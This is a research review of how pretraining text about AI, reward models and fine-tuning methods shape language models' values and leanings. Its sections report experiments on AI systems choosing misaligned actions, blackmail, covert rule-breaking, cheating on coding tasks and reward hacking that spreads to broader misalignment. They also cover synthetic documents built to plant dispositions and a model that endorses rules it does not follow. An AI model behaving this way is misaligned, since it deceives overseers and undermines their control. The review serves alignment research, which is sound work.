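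The proposed mechanism is out-of-context learning applied to the model itself. In pretraining, the model learns how AIs tend to behave in text. It then learns from a prompt, or from later training, that it is an AI. If it uses those descriptions to predict what it should do next, it will behave like the AIs they describe. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the resulting mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when asked to act as an AI assistant.

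Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that descriptions of AIs have different effects from descriptions of their users. They trained Qwen on documents that Tice and colleagues had released about misaligned AI. The trained model endorsed the antisocial account of users only 7.8% of the time, and in the fishery, 5 of the 15 groups containing one agent trained this way lasted the year.

### Models trained with and without text about AI

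To test the hypothesis, Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, keeping the design fixed and varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on unfiltered web text. For a second, they filtered out documents that mentioned AI or portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and repeats of the remaining documents filled the gap. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining. These documents described AIs choosing misaligned actions for one model and aligned actions for the other, and took the form of research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

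The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents were based on the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. A model that did well on those questions might therefore have absorbed the answers from the documents. No synthetic documents were based on the textbook questions, so they are the better test of generalisation, although they share the two-option format and many themes with the article questions.

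Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining or in a short stage after it. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The post-training figures come from tests with the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

| Text about AI | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
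| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 47% | 41% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

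Before post-training, removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on both sets of questions. This is the best evidence that ordinary web text contributes to misaligned answers. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate by six points on the article questions and left it unchanged on the textbook questions. Adding aligned documents had a much larger effect, which extended to the textbook questions, so overlap between the documents and the questions can't fully explain it.

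Tice and colleagues found that aligned documents about high-stakes decisions reduced misaligned choices much more than aligned fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They suggest this may be because much of a story's text is plot and scenery, or because a small model can't generalise from a kindly companion to a decision about its own successor. The aligned documents had little effect on most personality scores.

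### What survived post-training

All the models went through the same post-training. Afterwards, the model trained with the aligned documents still made fewer misaligned choices on the article questions, 12% compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. With an instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the figures were 9% and 34%.

The model that received misaligned documents throughout training ended up at 27%, well below the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may give a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can suppress more easily. But the models that received misaligned documents late ended up above the unfiltered model on the article questions and barely above it on the textbook ones. If exposure is the explanation, it still has to account for why the timing reversed the effect.

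The result is also harder to interpret because, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the model trained with misaligned documents throughout became substantially less misaligned, even though these documents were as common as before. The researchers can't explain this. They had the resources for only one training run per condition, and their error bars measure variation between prompts, not between runs, so some of the differences in the table might change if they trained the models again.

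A model can also reach a low rate of misaligned choices without the synthetic documents. The public 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model, trained before these documents existed, chose the misaligned option 14% of the time on the article questions. Tice and colleagues' own post-training examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI, which may be why they hardly changed the unfiltered model's rate.

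### OpenAI's larger test

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model the size of o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model from 2025. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, a second on the same amount of misaligned ones, and a third skipped this step. All three then received reasoning training, which combined example answers with reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and related subjects. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

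The three models ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues. The differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models mostly chose the aligned option.

The pattern did not hold in chat, where the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar scores on five of the seven evaluations. The aligned documents gave better results in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, and the misaligned documents gave better results on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both models scored at least as well as the one trained without the documents.

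OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures may make the subject more salient to a model, whichever choice the AI in the document makes. Extra training on documents of any kind might also have helped. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no comparison model trained on unrelated text.

OpenAI also tested the models as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. It checked whether they covertly broke rules or cheated on impossible coding problems. The model trained with aligned documents did best on two of the tests and worst on another, and the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

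Both studies provide evidence that documents about AI behaviour can change a model's choices in scenarios similar to those in the documents, but neither shows that misaligned documents reliably make a finished assistant worse. The large benefit of aligned documents has been shown only on multiple-choice questions, since OpenAI did not consistently find a similar benefit in chat or agentic tasks. OpenAI also did not train a model on filtered text, so its experiment does not show how much ordinary web writing about AI matters.

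### Whether post-training matters more

Before either study, AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) argued that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment. The AI Futures Project had a stake in the question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about an AI that deceives its developers, and critics told it that such writing might cause the problem it warned about. Tice and colleagues later based one of their test questions on a passage from the scenario.

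The AI Futures Project points out that Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, despite all the text about murderous robots, and that it seems to care about animals more than most writers on the web do. The project attributes this to post-training. It also expected reinforcement learning on difficult tasks to take up a growing share of computation and to encourage a drive to succeed by any means, whatever characters the model had read about. It conceded that it knew of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computation to its influence on values.

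A 2025 Anthropic experiment trained Claude on fake documents that described it as a habitual reward hacker, meaning a model that exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. This training made Claude more likely to cheat. Post-training aimed at the model's behaviour then removed most of the effect, though a slight increase remained in one version.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post commented that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when it meets a situation that post-training did not cover. If so, a model's everyday politeness would be weak evidence of how it would behave in unusual situations. OpenAI found no consistent effect of the documents in its agentic tests, but those tests cover only a few unusual situations.

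OpenAI's results fit the AI Futures Project's view fairly well, since further reinforcement learning changed the chat and agentic scores more than the choice of documents did. The lasting effect of aligned documents in Tice and colleagues' models counts against the strongest version of that view. Differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. OpenAI used one kind of document, a smaller dose and a single insertion point after pretraining, and it acknowledges that other data, more tokens or earlier insertion might work better. Tice and colleagues' table partly supports the point about timing. Adding aligned documents last had the largest immediate effect, but adding them throughout gave the lowest rate of misaligned choices after post-training.

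### Described rules and demonstrated rules

More training text may not be enough. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in models with up to 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

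Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still state the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so an interview would have given a misleading picture of its choices.

They also tested the two of the charter's seven rules that appeared in the documents but not in the task examples. GLM-4.5-Air complied with these rules 53% of the time after training on the documents and 19% without them. For a smaller Google model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced stories of dispatchers applying the two rules with general descriptions. Part of what looks like learning from description may therefore be imitation of examples written as prose. The same could be true of Tice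 and colleagues' documents, which narrate an AI's choice in a specific situation and its reasons for rejecting the alternative.

A new description may also conflict with associations the model has already learned. Models that learn to reward hack can start misbehaving in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this by adding documents to midtraining that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned after they learned to do it. An instruction during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny found that synthetic documents could steer a model predictably when they introduced a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an old one.

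## How fine-tuning keeps, amplifies or replaces earlier leanings

A base model starts post-training with leanings it learned from its corpus. Most methods adjust the model's existing probabilities, so two base models can go through the same post-training and still favour different answers.

### What a reward does to a base model

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for some answers and usually penalise it for moving far from the model it started as. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, p(y) the probability that the trained model gives it, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

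Σ p(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the pretraining loss. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. The maximum is at

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, call the right-hand side p*(y). Then ln p₀(y) equals ln p*(y) − β r(y) + ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the rewards and leaves (1/β) ln Z, minus 1/β times the divergence of p from p*. That divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*.

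Suppose two base models answer a question with either "Love" or "Freedom". The first gives "Love" a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.8. Both receive a reward of 1 for "Love" and 0 for "Freedom", with β set to 1. The reward multiplies the weight of "Love" by e, or about 2.72. For the first model, that weight becomes 0.54 against 0.80 for "Freedom", so the new probability of "Love" is 0.54/1.34, or about 0.40. For the second model, it is 2.17/2.37, or about 0.92. Both models are now more likely to answer "Love" than before, but the first still answers "Freedom" more often.

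The odds of "Love" were 16 times higher in the second model before training and remain so afterwards. A stronger reward can make this difference hard to see, but it doesn't remove it. With β at 5, both models nearly always answer "Love", with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.998, but the ratio of their odds is still 16. If a starting model gave "Love" a probability of zero, no reward could raise it.

### Reward models with leanings of their own

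The example assumes that both models receive the same reward. But developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of answers, so the reward model may inherit leanings too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2.

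Their method grew out of an earlier study in which some of the same researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both models on the same preference data.

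Christian and colleagues went beyond two words by using psychologists' lists of words for two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The researchers compared how the ten reward models ranked these words as answers to 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

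For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect approval. The effect was medium-sized. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, since both families had more communion words than agency words at the top.

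A second set of word lists, for moral concepts, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words for authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing. That looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than approval of authority.

Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so it existed before any preference training. The researchers did not trace it to particular documents. Gemma and Llama differ in both design and corpora, and either difference could contribute to the split.

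If a reward model shares the leaning of the model it trains, the two can reinforce each other. In the invented example, suppose the first model's reward model gives "Love" a reward of 0.5 and the second model's gives it 1.5. After training, the models' probabilities of "Love" are 0.29 and 0.95, and the odds differ by a factor of about 43 instead of 16.

### A score for the difference between two models

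The fine-tuning formula also works in reverse. Given any two language models, we can ask what reward would have turned the first into the second. Rearranging the formula gives

r(y) = (1/β) (ln p(y) − ln p₀(y)) + a constant

so the difference between the two models' log probabilities acts as an implicit reward. Ranking tokens by this difference should reveal what the second model favours relative to the first.

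The difference alone gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever write. A stray symbol whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million has a log difference of 13.8. For "Love" rising from 0.2 to 0.8, the difference is only 1.39. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply it by the average of the two probabilities:

score(y) = ½ (p₀(y) + p(y)) × (ln p(y) − ln p₀(y))

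This is called the mixture-weighted log-ratio. "Love" now scores 0.69 and the stray symbol about 0.000007. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score.

To test the score, the researchers planted a leaning in Gemma 2 2B by fine-tuning it to answer questions about the best thing with one of ten words from the authority list, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". On nine prompts held out of training, the fine-tuned model always answered with one of the ten words. The researchers then compared it with the original Gemma using eight candidate scores. With the prompt formatted as in training, four of the scores, including the mixture-weighted log-ratio, ranked all ten words at the top. With different formatting, the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied for best with a version weighted only by the second model's probability. Of the ten moral word lists, only the authority list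 had an average score above zero.

This test was easy because the researchers had repeated the training examples 50 times, until the model answered with almost nothing but the planted words. A leaning that appears in one answer out of twenty, or that shows only over several sentences, would be much harder to find. Calculating the score also requires a second model for comparison, and the result can't show which of the two is closer to neutral.

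In a comparison of the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama, with a score of 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, in Gemma's favour, but the token that most distinguished Gemma was a formatting mark, the pair of asterisks that starts bold text, at −0.51. Word fragments also complicate the comparison. "Har", which is probably the beginning of the communion word "Harmony", scored in Llama's favour.

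All 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (up to 70 billion weights) and Gemma 2 models (up to 27 billion) used the same question about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### Identical preference data

Existing reward models differ in how their developers trained them, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data and settings for both. Training raised the score of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other.

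When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed at first. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

Experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset suggested that removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the 77,000 pairs and persisted after training on 106,000 pairs from the second dataset.

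These runs are good evidence that the starting model matters, because nothing else differed. How long its influence lasts is less certain. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights might erase more of the starting model's influence. The researchers also tracked the rankings on only one question. Ordinary preference data probably contain few comparisons between love and freedom, so training on them would do little to change how the reward models rank the two.

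### Where supervised fine-tuning sets the stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that supervised fine-tuning largely determines a model's values. They followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

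The models' stances changed early in supervised fine-tuning, in a direction that depended on the examples. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and this probability was already near its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of tasks and answers written by a model, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. These changes matched the most common stance in each dataset. Among the examples relevant to the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, although the developers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

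Preference optimisation on two popular datasets then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is a little too strong, because on climate change one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and another by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

They attribute the generally small changes to the preference data, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in length, tone or style and took similar stances. If a supportive answer and an opposing one earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same.

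To test this explanation, the researchers created 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. They then trained models to prefer one side or the other. The outcome depended on the method:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method with a penalty like the one in the formula. It barely changed Llama 3 3B's support for immigration, whichever side the data preferred. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.
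- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It strongly increased support when the data preferred supportive answers. When the data preferred opposing answers, it moved the model only part of the way.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that the stages of training play similar roles in much larger models. Researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning. On tests that included moral dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat on coding tasks, these models scored about the same as the finished products. The comparison separates the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of the reinforcement learning that follows it, but not from that of pretraining, and Google DeepMind credits pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together.

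### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides their stances. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied only the stances. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

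For each pair, they built eleven training sets with the same questions. The share of examples that gave the first group's answer, here called m, ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They trained the base models of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on each set. All five training paths began with supervised fine-tuning, and four added DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the average. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used an even mixture (m = 0.5).

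Liu and colleagues define a model's agreement score as

agreement = n₁/(n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ is the number of answers that match the first group and n₂ the number that match the second. The amplification score is agreement − m when m is above 0.5, and m − agreement when m is below 0.5. If 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer and the model gives it on 84 of 100 questions and the Republican answer on the other 16, agreement is 0.84 and amplification is 0.14, or 14 points.

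In the tests, the models answered both reworded training questions and questions that training had not covered. The table gives the average amplification, in points, across the three base models and the three pairs of groups, leaving out the even mixture and the two extremes.

| Training path | Covered questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
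| Supervised, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| Supervised, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions their training data covered, the models exaggerated the majority in that data. They still shifted towards that majority on new questions, but by less than its share of the data. Amplification was weaker when training ended with GRPO than when it ended with DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO made the models so confident that their sampled answers were nearly all alike, which left GRPO with few differences to reward.

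Part of the amplification arises because the researchers recorded only the option with the highest probability, which turns any majority into 100%, as in the "mutiny" example. A model that had learned the proportions perfectly would therefore have an average amplification of 25 points, and all five paths amplified less than that.

Liu and colleagues argue that using only the top option does not cause the amplification, because it persisted, though at a lower level, when they used the models' full probabilities. This second measure also has a weakness, because it compares the model's probabilities with the survey respondents' answers, and the two groups of respondents often answered similarly. Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose "yes", so that "yes" is labelled as the Democratic answer in the training data. A model trained on a 70:30 mixture that gives "yes" a probability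 of exactly 0.7 is 0.15 from the Democrats and 0.25 from the Republicans. The difference of 0.1 equals the whole distance between the groups, so the model receives the maximum agreement of 1, although it has exaggerated nothing in its training data.

When the training mixture was even, the models spread their probabilities across the options after supervised fine-tuning but were much more confident after DPO. The data gave them no reason to prefer either side, so DPO itself evidently sharpens the probabilities.

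Reasoning reduced the amplification. In this version of the experiment, the training examples included a short chain of reasoning, written by GPT-5.4, for the given answer, and the models reasoned before they chose. Agreement with each group stayed close to that group's share of the opinions in the data. On the two paths that ended with DPO, agreement changed less than the share did. The models still learned the leaning, since agreement with a group rose with its share.

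When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options as a further check, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to favour certain option numbers rather than the opinions next to them. The changes in agreement are real, but they can't all be called changes in values.

### Removing a leaning

Liu and colleagues next tried to reverse the partisan leanings they had trained into the models. They began with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99 after supervised fine-tuning. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version to equal agreement with both parties when between 40% and 60% of the new mixture was Democratic. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to where they had started. It brought a strongly partisan model back to the middle only when a clear majority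 of the examples came from the other side.

The two methods' objectives explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the proportions in the new examples, and the best match doesn't depend on the model's earlier leaning. DPO measures each change relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. If a share m of the pairs prefers answer A to answer B, the loss is lowest when

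new odds of A = old odds of A × (m/(1 − m))^β

with β as in the fine-tuning formula. For an even mixture, m/(1 − m) is 1, so the old odds stay exactly as they were. For an uneven one, the effect can be very large. The DPO setting in this study corresponds to a β of 10, so a 60:40 majority ideally multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that starts out undecided would end up choosing the majority answer 98% of the time. The same equation therefore accounts for DPO's tendency to keep an old leaning under balanced data and to amplify a new one under unbalanced data.

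Real training doesn't reach this ideal. Liu and colleagues also used a learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO. That choice may explain some of the difference in how much each method changed the models.

GRPO failed to reverse the leaning of a model that had first learned only Republican answers. The model still favoured those answers after GRPO on any mixture, including one that rewarded only Democratic answers. This run had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model probably wrote Democratic answers too rarely for training to reward them.

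Even a successful reversal may not completely replace the earlier leaning. Liu and colleagues halved the weight changes from the last stage of training in models that had learned Republican answers and later switched to Democratic ones. In the models with two training stages, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped to Republican ones, compared with 1% when both stages had favoured Democrats. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore respond very differently to further changes.

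### Leanings that pass to student models

Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues used pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers with opposite leanings and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from a general knowledge test, a test of common sense or a set of school mathematics problems. None of the datasets contained opinion questions. They then trained three smaller models on these answers and compared how the students of opposite teachers answered the survey questions.

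On average, students leaned the same way as their teachers for every dataset and student model, but the effect was small. The teachers' agreement scores differed by 62.8 points on covered questions, while their students' scores differed by 3.6 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.5 for Qwen3 1.7B and 5.6 for OLMo 2 1B.

Answer labels could explain part of this. The common-sense questions have options numbered 1 and 2, and teachers chose option 1 anywhere from 13% to 95% of the time. A student could copy its teacher's habit and apply it to the survey questions, which also have numbered options. But the leaning also passed through mathematics solutions that the teacher wrote out in full, which had no option numbers.

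Researchers call it subliminal learning when a student picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs that have no apparent connection with it. The usual demonstration uses a teacher with a favourite animal that writes only sequences of numbers. Whether the trait can reach a student built on a different base model is in dispute:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Qwen students of a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training.
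- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found weak transfer from Qwen to Llama. The Llama student went from never naming cats to naming them in a few percent of answers, while a Qwen student trained on the same numbers did so in 57–80%.
- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied base models rather than chat models and found that teacher and student need not share their initial weights, corpus, size or architecture.

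Liu and colleagues found small gaps between their student models, which fits the view that transfer across model families is possible but usually weak. Sharing a family with the teacher was no great advantage in their study, since the OLMo student picked up more from its Llama teachers than the Llama student did.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering out example answers with an undesirable trait before supervised fine-tuning often works surprisingly poorly at keeping that trait out of the model. It examined traits in Gemini such as negative emotion and confusion about the date. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers may therefore import some of that model's leanings, even after checking the answers for opinions.

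### Why some leanings last and others don't

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because Bhatia and colleagues measured how far a model moves during training, while Christian and colleagues measured how far apart two models remain. Both distances can be large at once, as in the example with "Love" and "Freedom", where the first model's probability doubled but the models still gave different answers.

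Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed both effects in one experiment, reported in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated from the answers how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets with two methods, DPO and PPO. Most of the change came in the first quarter of preference training. As expected, the dataset that emphasises harmlessness led to more weight on kindness. But Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did with every pairing of dataset and method, although both had gone through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Since the experiment started from instruction-following models, the lasting difference may come from Alibaba's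 and Meta's own post-training as well as from pretraining.

The content of the later data matters too. WildChat contains many neutral answers on political topics, and the models' stances on those topics changed. A preference dataset that contained little about love and freedom left much of the difference between Llama and Gemma in place. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned compassion for animals from synthetic documents in midtraining. Further training on coding preserved this compassion better than training on general helpful answers, by 32 percentage points on English test questions and 26 points on questions in other languages. Coding examples rarely bear on how to treat animals, while general assistant answers do so much more often. This may also help explain why the aligned documents about AI still had an effect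 after Tice and colleagues' post-training, which dealt mostly with misuse.

These experiments test different kinds of value, from single words to political stances, tact and safety. A model can adopt a new stance on immigration without changing how it ranks "Love" and "Freedom", and neither result can be used to predict changes in its broader assumptions, such as how safe the world is. Liu and colleagues removed only leanings that they had recently trained into their models, so their experiments don't show whether leanings from pretraining can be removed. They could not measure any earlier opinions because, before fine-tuning, their base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions. A leaning that a model learned from trillions of words might be harder to remove.

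The evidence also lacks controlled training experiments on large models. Christian and colleagues used models with 2 and 3 billion weights, and the other open models trained in these studies had at most 8 billion. The split between "Freedom" and "Love" grew with size in finished models, which suggests that larger models don't lose such leanings automatically. The Gemini comparison covers far larger models but keeps the pretraining fixed. To measure how much of a leaning survives at that scale, a developer would have to pretrain two large models on different text and give both the same post-training, as Tice and colleagues did with much smaller ones.

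## Measuring framings from a model's answers

The simplest way to look for framings in a model is to ask it questions and score the answers. This requires no access to the weights or the training text, so it works on commercial models too. But the score depends on both the model and how researchers ask the questions.

### A questionnaire about the world

Psychologists have given some questionnaires to thousands of people, and researchers can compare those answers with a model's. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used the Primals Inventory, which measures very general beliefs about the world. It has 18 statements, such as "I tend to see the world as pretty safe", and six possible answers, from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (5). The researchers reverse the scores for negatively worded statements, then average the answers into four scales, which have norms from 5,171 adults.

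| Scale | Statements | High scorers see the world as | Human mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 15 | Good overall | 3.35 | 0.73 |
| Safe | 6 | Safe and cooperative | 2.88 | 0.91 |
| Enticing | 7 | Abundant and worth exploring | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| Alive | 5 | Having intentions and a purpose | 3.01 | 1.15 |

The first scale reuses most of the statements from the other three.

Eight models from six developers took the inventory ten times each, seeing one statement at a time with no memory of earlier answers. As a group, they scored below the human mean on all four scales, with the largest gap for Alive and the smallest for Enticing. The models also differed from one another less than people do. Claude Opus 5 came close to the human mean on Good, Safe and Enticing, while GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest scores on Good and Safe.

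The norms come from volunteers who were mostly American and English-speaking, so the gap shows how a model's answers differ from those people's. Some statements also mean something different when a model answers them. One statement on the Alive scale describes a feeling that "events are happening in order to help me". An AI assistant might disagree because it has no life in which events could help it, regardless of how it represents the world.

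The researchers also gave the models a survey of 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, morality and the purpose of life. Each question offers several positions, 119 in all. The researchers shuffled the positions every time and calculated how often each model chose each one. No human norms exist for this survey, so it can compare models only with one another.

On 53 of the 119 positions, either all eight models always chose the position or none ever did. They agreed, for example, that people are equal and interdependent, that the political order is unjust and that life is worth living. The 53 include positions that no model chose, so agreement on one question with three options can add three to the count. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism. On average, two attempts by the same model differed on 13% of the questions, and attempts by two different models differed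 on 22%, so a single attempt is a poor guide to how models differ.

The context also changed the answers. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or a tax accountant hardly affected its scores on the inventory, but it moved many of its positions on the survey. As a philosopher, the model leaned towards a spiritual account of reality, and as an accountant, towards hierarchical authority. When the researchers let two copies of a model talk freely for 60 messages and then put the conversation in the prompt, scores on all four scales of the inventory rose towards the human averages.

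### One base model and its post-trained version

To find out where the low scores came from, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the inventory to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive, and slightly below it on Enticing. The post-trained model scored significantly lower on Good, Safe and Alive, falling below the human range on all three, and about the same on Enticing. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in users' requests may come to represent the world as less safe and less good.

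Comparing one pair of models can't establish this. Meta's post-training combined example answers, selection by a reward model, preference optimisation and safety training, and the comparison changes all of them at once. Other developers' methods might have a different effect. The researchers also had to question the two models differently. The base model can't use a chat format, so they gave it each statement as a plain transcript. Its answers varied more, and the researchers gave it the inventory 20 times instead of ten.

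That extra variation matters because random answers average 2.5. If the human range is one standard deviation either side of the mean, 2.5 falls inside it for Safe and Alive, just below it for Good and well below it for Enticing. A base model that partly guessed would score within the human range on Safe and Alive regardless of what it had learned. The post-trained model's scores are too low to be explained by guessing. Testing a model family whose developer releases a version after each training stage, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose, would show which stage lowers the scores.

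### American answers from Chinese models

Questionnaires can also show which population a model resembles. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries, using two surveys:

- The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements about care, equality, reward according to merit, loyalty, authority and purity. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.
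- The World Values Survey supplied 19 questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified. The human answers came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants.

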